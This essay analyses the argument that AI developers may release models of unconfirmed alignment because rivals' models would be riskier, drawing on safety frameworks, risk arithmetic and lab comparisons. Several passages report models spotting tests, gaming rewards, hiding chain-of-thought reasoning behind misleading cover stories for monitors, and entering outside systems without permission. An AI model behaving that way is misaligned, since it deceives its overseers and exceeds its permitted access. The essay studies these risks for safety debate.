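# Releasing an AI model of unconfirmed alignment because a rival's would be less safe

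## What it means to release a model whose alignment is unconfirmed

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes finish one that they cannot show to be safe. Some of them argue that they should release it anyway, because holding it back would leave customers, money and influence to rivals who check their models less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used some version of this comparative argument, and all three stand to gain commercially if it is right. Critics answer that it feeds a race between developers, shifts the standard of acceptable risk, and could be used to justify almost any release. Judging the dispute requires being clear about what a developer does and does not know when it releases a model.

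### Aligned, and known to be aligned

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via WPXI, 2026) defines alignment as the process of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. People also use the word for the result, a model that does what its developer and users intend even when nobody is watching or another course would earn it a better score. Misuse is a partly separate problem, in which a person wants the model's help with something harmful, such as a weapon or a break-in. Developers address it with filters and account checks as well as training.

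A model can be aligned even if its developer cannot show that it is. Engineers can load-test a bridge to check that it is sound, but nobody has an equivalent test for a large AI model, so a developer can test one for months, find nothing wrong and still not know whether it is aligned. An "unconfirmed model" is one that may well be aligned, but whose alignment no available test can establish with the confidence the stakes require.

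Whether a model's alignment counts as confirmed under that definition depends on the stakes. Being 98% sure would be enough for a model that suggests recipes, but a 2% chance of hidden bad aims is too high for a model that runs unattended on a company's servers or helps design its own successors.

### What a passed test is worth

Some harmful behaviour is too rare for tests to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a developer that runs ten thousand test tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while customers who give the model ten million tasks a day will encounter it about ten times a day. Customers also use models in ways that no tester thought of, and a new model may have abilities that no tester knew to look for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal measurements of how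 well its successive models predict text, which he regards as the best guide to their general ability. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), he expects new abilities to appear as the scores improve further, does not know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Training can make matters worse. In reinforcement learning, a scoring program grades a model's attempts at tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade. If cheating earns a high grade, training strengthens cheating, and a model that has learned to cheat this way tends to do well on tests. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) describes such cheating as a growing problem, because more capable models are better at gaming their rewards and sometimes get past safety guardrails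 to do it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly, which limits what passing tests can show. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that its model is misaligned. An aligned model passes every test, and a misaligned one passes each test half the time, independently. After ten passes in a row, the chance that the model is misaligned drops to about one in 9,200. Now suppose that one in five misaligned models can spot tests and will behave well in all of them. Ten passes then leave a chance of about one in 46. Ten thousand more would still leave it at about one in 46, because almost all the remaining risk comes from misaligned models that these tests cannot catch. The inputs are invented, but any share of test-spotting models above zero puts a floor under the chance of misalignment, however many of these tests the model passes.

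Nobody knows the real share, but Pachocki expects it to get worse. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects models to notice more often when someone is testing or training them, and current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further.

A hidden goal is the hardest case, because it may not show in ordinary behaviour. If a model's real aim would be easier to pursue after release, behaving well until then serves that aim, and its record looks the same as an aligned model's. Researchers have had one partial way to check for this. They get models to write out their reasoning step by step before acting, and monitors (people or other models) read it for signs of trouble. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes concealed this reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. These sources are anonymous and Mills gives no rates,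 so it is hard to tell how common this is. Even occasional cases weaken the method, though, because it relies on the written reasoning being a fair account of the real reasoning.

The alternative is to examine the model's internal workings directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks good choices can make the risks very small, though never exactly zero. Pachocki wants developers to agree on capability limits and stay below them until they pass a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, for example by finding a method that could replace reading the models' written reasoning. His proposal suggests that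 he does not think today's tools will be enough for future models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that it remains unclear what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

### Kinds of release

A developer can keep a model of unconfirmed alignment for use inside the company instead of releasing or shelving it. Staff and the AI agents working for them then use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and the public may not know that it exists. Such a model can still do harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and models that were not on sale caused some of the worst incidents of 2026. Amodei now wants compulsory risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally,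 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones.

The developer can instead give access only to selected customers, whom it vets, monitors and can cut off. Some people would release the strongest models no more widely than this, and would offer outsiders access only through particular products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* (2026) relays this idea from the Axios report.

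Once a model is on general sale, almost anyone with an account can use it. The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can add filters, study suspicious use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

A developer that publishes the weights gives all of that up. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Once they are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

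Misuse gets more likely as more people gain access to a model, but a misaligned model can do damage with no customers at all if it has free access to its developer's code, computers and research. Wider release adds to the danger by giving the model more places to act. Because some of the danger begins with internal use, "holding back" has to cover not releasing a finished model, releasing it only to a few users, and delaying its training or release.

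### Safety frameworks, absolute risk and marginal risk

Developers set out how they intend to make these choices in published safety frameworks, which cover the risks they test for and the safeguards they require before going ahead. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the earlier versions, the company named certain abilities as thresholds and committed to having matching safeguards in place once a model reached them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy completely, turning to published safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from its models. Anthropic wrote these rules for itself and can change them. Some developers' frameworks also cover what to do when rivals go ahead without comparable safeguards.

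Frameworks can count risk in two ways. The first is absolute risk, the total chance of harm from a model. If a new model has a 3 in 1,000 chance of helping someone carry out a mass poisoning in its first year, that is its absolute risk for that harm, however many similar models other developers have released.

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds over a chosen baseline. Suppose that with rivals' models already on sale, the chance of such a poisoning is 5 in 1,000, and that would-be poisoners could do nearly everything with those models that they could do with the new one. If the new release raises the chance to 5.5 in 1,000, its marginal risk is 0.5 in 1,000, a sixth of the absolute figure of 3 in 1,000. If the baseline is instead a world without any such models, the marginal risk is 3 in 1,000. The comparative argument relies on the marginal figure.

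All these numbers came from nowhere, of course, and a developer with an unconfirmed model is not much better placed to supply them.

### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's February 2026 policy, calls this predicament the "grey zone". A developer in the grey zone cannot make a good case that the risk from its model is low, but it also cannot persuade regulators, rivals or the public that the risk is high. Karnofsky thinks the early advocates of safety frameworks, himself included, were wrong to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross, early enough for a company to act and clearly enough for governments to notice. He now expects developers to spend a long time in the grey zone.

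His example is from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. They consist of one standard for guarding a model's weights against theft and another for preventing misuse, especially by people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plans that Anthropic had described the previous October included checks on customers who needed looser settings, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for blocking newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

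Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer make a strong enough case that its model would not let a novice build such a weapon, but it had not found that the model would. More than nine months later, after much more work, including a randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

In that case Anthropic could act without settling the question. Filters on a narrow set of topics inconvenience most users little, and they are worth having even if the fear behind them turns out to be exaggerated. Unconfirmed alignment is harder to guard against this way. A filter for weapons recipes does nothing about an agent with the wrong aims, and a model that can mislead its testers may be able to mislead its monitors too. Monitoring and tight limits on what a model can access still help, but the developer is then relying on safeguards that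 the model may be working around.

The same uncertainty also affects the thresholds that bear on alignment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like.

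The people who make such judgements have a stake in the outcome. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure, under the older rules, to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause. He does not believe the company made unreasonable calls. Because he works there, his admission of pressure probably deserves more weight than his reassurance.

### The position in late 2026

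Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). Several intrusions happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test for its case, so they are weak evidence of hidden aims but much better evidence that developers had misjudged what their models could reach and would do. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, calling it a "public nuisance". Developers also have less time to study each model. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast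 as a year earlier.

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Her sources were more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the internal debates, so "many" could mean a vocal minority. Some sources think the problem has a technical solution, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff are arguing over whether future top models should stay inside the companies for good, and some fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

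Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also keeping some finished models from general sale, but for a different reason: it is waiting for better systems to detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026). Amodei still rejects a full halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever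 came to believe otherwise.

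## The comparative argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in April, opens with a developer's own statement of the comparative argument. Older versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thinks that was the wrong target, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem that no developer can fix alone. It says the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore explaining in advance why it might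 not stop if a careless rival overtook it, without claiming that one was about to.

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it expects to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. The lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. Under the industry standard, a developer should have a strong argument that training has not given its models dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic promises to log and analyse its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds, but it offers no guarantee about "the safety level of AI this advanced". Its own rules could therefore allow it to release a model of unconfirmed alignment that falls short of the standard it recommends to everyone.

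### Why Anthropic opposes stopping alone

When Anthropic changed its policy, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company no longer felt one-sided commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. In his view, one company pausing while the rest sprint does not make the world safer. The blogger accepts the logic but is still alarmed that the industry's firmest safety promise was dropped once it became a disadvantage.

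Karnofsky, who pushed for the change for about a year, has given more detailed reasons. Unlike some people, he does not think today's race between developers is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to press on but all would be better off if all held back. An offer of mutual restraint can help in a prisoner's dilemma, but he says some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning.

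He also doubts that a pause would prompt governments to act. He expects that if a developer in the grey zone paused, people would mostly think it was crying wolf. Pausing could also set the developer back enormously. He thinks the old policy implied protecting model weights against state-backed attackers within about two years, and he sees no plausible way to do that without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

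Karnofsky allows for exceptions. He writes that a pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, and that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. But he objects to promising a pause in advance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the result more critically in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one.

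The exception for rivals is older than the 2026 policy. METR, with Karnofsky's help, proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023. It suggested that a developer might carry on if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too strong, partly because it assumed that tests would clearly show the danger. That is a fair reason, but the change also removes a deterrent, because a company that first had to declare its own work unsafe would not use the comparative argument lightly.

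### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more hopeful reason for staying near the front. Amodei says that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

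Amodei defended the strategy on X in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin was unhappy with Anthropic's response to criticism of its leaked draft AI bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine complaints, which include $500 billion in computing deals, the abandoned commitment to slow down, and a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, including its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

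The item on Amodei's list most relevant to release is the company's Mythos-class models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had them in February but did not put them on general sale until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks the wait "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was therefore citing a delayed release as evidence for a strategy that depends on being at the frontier.

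His November essay describes how good practices are supposed to spread. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The race to the top is a theory about setting an example. As Mowshowitz points out, it does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. It gives a developer a reason to stay near the frontier, which is different from a reason to release any particular model.

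The argument also depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to have influence. According to Constantin's report, Amodei said the strategy only works if the company practising it is at the frontier. His post makes the weaker claim that the forces behind the strategy are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A developer whose influence would only weaken as it fell behind can weigh that loss against the risk it would avoid by waiting, but if it would lose all influence, hardly any wait would be worthwhile. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as conceding in November that a company can run the race to the top from second or joint first place.

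### Five premises

Put together, these statements yield an argument with five premises:

1. A rival will field a comparable model anyway.
2. The careful developer's model is safer than the rival's.
3. Releasing it displaces some of the rival's risk.
4. The race effect does not cancel that gain.
5. Holding back costs influence that matters for safety, and no middle course does better.

The list is a reconstruction. Anthropic's leaders state some of these premises openly and take others for granted.

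The best evidence that a rival will release a comparable model anyway is how quickly others catch up. Constantin reports that in October, eight months after Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The comparison covers only one skill and comes from a company with a stake in it. Still, such a short gap makes it hard to believe that holding back a model would keep these abilities out of the world for good. But holding back could delay them, and software companies can fix many flaws in eight months. A developer that treats a rival's future model as if it were already on sale therefore understates the value of holding back.

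Amodei's case for a safety gap rests on his view that the danger from a model depends heavily on how its developer builds it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by CA23, a pseudonymous critic of the company, credits Anthropic with models that are "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, meaning roughly that they misbehave less in ordinary, visible ways. But nobody can establish how safe an unconfirmed model is, so the careful developer has to be confident that its model is safer than the rival's without knowing how safe either one is. That confidence can be reasonable, just as people can know that a locked house is less likely to be burgled than the unlocked one next door without knowing the burglary rate. But a model's hidden goal, unlike an unlocked door, might not show up in any comparison of ordinary behaviour.

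The displacement premise gets the least attention. Anthropic does not claim in the introduction to its policy that people who use its models stop using riskier ones. Yet the everyday form of the argument, that holding back would leave the field to worse developers, depends on a similar claim. The release has to take customers, money or influence away from the rival, and that loss has to make the rival's model less dangerous.

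Mowshowitz mainly objects to the race effect. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also run a "race to the top" on safety practices, and that this draws other companies into both races. He doesn't think this is worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate. The obvious reply is that the other companies were already racing. If so, the question is how much faster or less careful one more release makes them.

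The premise about influence holds only if no middle course would do better. A developer can release a model to vetted customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or delay release for a while. It can also make its restraint conditional on that of others, as Anthropic has partly done by promising to follow the industry-wide standard wherever it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

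In September Amodei proposed three further steps: outside evaluators working inside the company with access much like its own risk teams', then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then negotiation with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and that this step lets outsiders check the company without slowing it down. Slowing down depended on others, including a US government willing to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could talk. By the end of November, however, Anthropic had delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone. The delay was short, but it implies that Anthropic did not think every one-sided delay was futile.

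The value of a place at the front is also somewhat uncertain. CA23 believes that Anthropic's real plan is to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. Influence also depends on trust, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic damaged that trust by abandoning promises people had relied on, making it harder for developers and governments to coordinate in the future.

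### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the chance that the careful developer's model causes a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the rival's does. If the careful developer holds back, the world faces *q*. If it releases, displacement (*d*) removes a share of the rival's risk and the race effect (*r*) adds some, so the rival's chance becomes

*q′* = *q*(1 − *d*) + *r*

If the two failures are independent, the chance that neither model causes a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q′*). The chance that at least one of them does is therefore

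1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q′*)

Suppose that *p* is 2%, *q* is 10% and there is no race effect. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Holding back leaves the risk at 10%. If the release displaces the rival's risk completely, the total falls to 2%. If it displaces none, the total rises to 11.8%, because both models now pose a risk.

| Choice | Displacement | Race effect | Rival's chance | Total risk |
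|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | – | – | 10% | 10% |
| Release | all | none | 0% | 2% |
| Release | half | none | 5% | 6.9% |
| Release | none | none | 10% | 11.8% |
| Release | half | 4 points | 9% | 10.8% |

The careful developer's model is equally safe in every row where it is released, and five times safer than the rival's was before the release. Whether releasing it helps depends on the other two columns. With no race effect, the release helps only if displacement is above about 18%.

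*q* has to account for the possibility that no comparable rival model appears. If the rival's model would be 10% likely to cause a catastrophe but has only a 15% chance of reaching the market, *q* is 1.5%. Releasing a model with a 2% chance of catastrophe is then a mistake, even if it displaces the rival's model entirely.

The argument also has to refer to the same rival throughout. In Anthropic's policy the rival is the developer with the weakest protections, and in Amodei's essay it can be an authoritarian power. But a release is usually most likely to win customers from a close competitor, which may be nearly as careful as the developer releasing the model. Suppose the released model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's model has a 10% chance, which the release reduces by only a twentieth, to 9.5%. The total risk from the two models rises from 10% to 11.3%. If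 the rival is instead a close competitor with a 3% chance, and the release reduces that by 40%, the total rises from 3% to 3.8%. With both rivals present, the total is 12.7% without the release and 12.9% with it. But someone who applies the close competitor's 40% reduction to the careless rival's 10% risk will calculate a fall from 10% to 7.9%, which makes the release look like an obvious gain.

That the two models would fail independently is also an assumption. Developers train their models in similar ways and may share blind spots, so both models could fail in the same circumstances. Such overlap makes a release look less harmful. If the careful developer's model would cause a catastrophe only where the rival's would have caused one too, releasing it with no displacement leaves the total risk at 10%, compared with 12% if the two never fail together.

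The same formula also covers release to vetted customers only. If that cuts the model's own chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.5% and still displaces 40% of the rival's risk, the total risk is about 6.5%, slightly lower than the 6.9% from a general release that displaces half. With other invented numbers, the general release could be safer. A developer that compares general release only with withholding the model entirely may therefore miss a safer option.

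The formula doesn't include benefits. Amodei gives them a lot of weight, and Anthropic says its risk reports will cover whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But weighing benefits against risks is a separate argument, which a developer could make even with no rivals.

### Three claims that people run together

The comparative argument often appears as one of three shorter claims, which sound alike but depend on different premises. Evidence for one may not support the others.

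The claim that "our model is the lesser evil" may mean only that the careful developer's model is less dangerous than the rival's, which requires nothing beyond the safety gap. For the claim to be a reason to release the model, the developer must also show that the rival's model is coming anyway, that the release will displace enough of its risk, and that the race effect will not undo the gain. In the example with no displacement, the developer's model is much less dangerous than the rival's, but releasing it still makes the world more dangerous. To show that a general release is the best choice, and not merely better than doing nothing, the developer must also rule out the options in between. The lesser-evil claim does not depend on influence, so a developer with no interest in setting an example could make it.

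A developer that says "our model adds little to existing risk" is making a claim about marginal risk, which Anthropic's risk reports now treat separately from absolute risk, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The claim requires that comparable models are already on the market or about to be, that the race effect is small, and that most of the harm the new model could do is harm existing models would have done anyway. The new model doesn't have to be safer than its rivals or displace them. An exact copy of a rival's model might add almost nothing to existing risk, however dangerous the original.

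The claim that the two models' harms overlap is most plausible for misuse, such as a poisoning planned with help that is already sold elsewhere. It is less plausible for misalignment. A model with hidden aims is an additional agent with its own access to computers and customers, so the rival's model does not substitute for it as one recipe might for another. Shared training methods might produce shared flaws, but the developer would need evidence for that. Even if the harms do overlap, this shows at most that the release does no extra harm, and the developer still needs another reason to go ahead.

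Amodei claims that staying at the frontier lets his company improve everyone's conduct. This requires that a careful developer influence its rivals, and that the resulting improvement be larger than the race effect. It doesn't require displacement, because rivals are supposed to become safer by copying the careful developer, even if they keep all their customers. In the example, with no displacement and no race effect, the careful developer's influence would have to cut the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to below about 8.2% to make up for the 2% risk from the careful developer's own model.

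There is some evidence of this kind of influence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic credits its policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks, and CA23 accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. Dubach cautions in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since regulatory pressure on all the labs could have had the same result. Even if Anthropic deserves the credit, writing a framework is much cheaper than withholding a profitable model, so rivals that copied its framework may not follow its example if it withholds a model.

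Amodei's claim also supports staying near the frontier more directly than it supports any single release. A company can stay at the frontier while holding back one model for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. To justify releasing a particular model of unconfirmed alignment on these grounds, the developer has to show that the influence it would lose by waiting outweighs the risk of releasing the model.

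## Is the careful developer's model really safer than the rival's?

A release that takes customers from a rival lowers the total risk only if the new model is safer than the one it displaces. Developers who say theirs is safer tend to cite their care over testing, disclosure and staffing, and sometimes their models' measured behaviour. But the argument depends on how likely each model is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can observe. Careful habits and good behaviour are evidence about that, but a developer could do better than its rival on both and still have a model almost as dangerous.

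### How large the gap has to be

In the earlier example the careful developer's model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's had 10%. With no race effect, the release helped if it displaced more than about 18% of the rival's risk. In general, a release lowers the total risk when

*p* + *q*(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) < *q*

which rearranges to

*d* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

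Displacement must therefore exceed the odds of a catastrophe from the careful developer's model divided by the odds of one from the rival's. With the rival's chance fixed at 10%, the threshold climbs quickly as the safety gap narrows:

| Careful developer's chance | Displacement needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 6% | 57% |
| 8% | 78% |
| 10% | 100% |

A model with a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe is clearly safer than a rival's with a 10% chance. But to avoid adding to the total risk, its release has to displace three times as much of the rival's risk as the release of a 2% model would. If the two models are equally dangerous, the release has to displace all of the rival's risk.

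When both risks are small, the threshold depends almost entirely on their ratio. It is 18% for risks of 2% and 10%, and would be 20% for risks of 0.02% and 0.1%. So a developer can make the argument without knowing how dangerous either model is, as long as it knows roughly how many times safer its own is.

### Grading the developers

Care is the easiest part to compare, because much of it is documented. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with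 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic received a C+ and the other two a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked only at what developers had promised in writing. They scored twelve safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them, with the four areas weighted equally. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

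| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Place in the 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3rd |
| Meta | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | 16% | 7th |
| DeepSeek | no framework | 8th |
| Mistral | no framework | 9th |

The median framework scored 18%. A company that matched the best score anyone achieved on every criterion would have reached 54%.

Both comparisons put the same two companies on top, but the order below them depends on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues point out that another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted factors such as published safety research. Standings can also change quickly. Between two editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

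Neither set of scores can be converted into a probability of catastrophe. eWEEK cautions that the index grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Stelling and colleagues gave companies credit for describing a process, whether or not it works, and could not check whether companies kept their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of test results), although its framework committed it to sharing those results. They also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, so the company's 34% is partly based on commitments it has since changed. On loss of control, the risk closest to misalignment, they found that developers mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. The more careful developers' lead is also not growing in every respect. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as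 capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Some differences in care between labs don't show up in documents. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that talking to Anthropic's technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other labs, because Anthropic's staff show more understanding and responsibility. He thinks OpenAI's problems run deeper, and cites the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports and left in protest at the industry's lack of care. But he also finds that many people at Anthropic expect to muddle through because they are better at running things than their competitors. This is one commentator's impression, but he is a critic of Anthropic with no obvious reason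 to flatter it.

### Comparing what the models do

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but got more answers wrong. All these models are long out of date, but the exercise shows that when developers can test each other's models, neither side's may be plainly safer. The result depended on which model and which fault the testers looked at.

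A more recent comparison went against Anthropic, the company with the best grades for care. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs in its hacking tests, 17 by a Claude model and 2 by a GPT model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

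The strength of the 17 to 2 split as evidence depends on how many runs each model had. If each had 61 and both were equally prone to such actions, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 1,400. If the Claude model had 100 of the 122 runs, 17 of the 19 actions would be roughly its expected share. Several actions in one run would also be weaker evidence than the same number in separate runs, since one bad decision can lead to others.

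Even a real difference in rates would not settle which model is safer. Testers had removed safeguards that customers would normally encounter, so the count is better evidence of the model's inclinations than of the product's danger. A more capable model may also get further with an unsanctioned plan than a weaker one with the same inclination. Overstepping while trying to finish a task is also a different fault from pursuing a hidden goal.

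Disclosed incidents are a worse basis for comparison, because a developer that searches harder finds more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had got into outside systems without permission. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the scan had missed some tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. Ranking developers by reported incidents would count the fourth case against Anthropic but nothing against a rival that never searched.

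METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids some of this by examining several developers in one exercise. It is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside a company start operating outside its control. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are also the top four companies in the index. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the most likely candidates for the careless rival, did not take part.

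### How well a developer knows its own model

A developer knows far more about its own model than about anyone else's, so it generally can't judge a rival's model better than it judges its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an unusually detailed self-assessment. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also describes a gap in one of the company's misuse filters that went unnoticed for eleven months.

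Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are very unlikely to have undetected, severe misalignment throughout their behaviour. Its evidence is its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It judges that each of these shows only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice testing more often than it believes, which could make both its tests of the current models and its favourable experience with earlier ones misleading.

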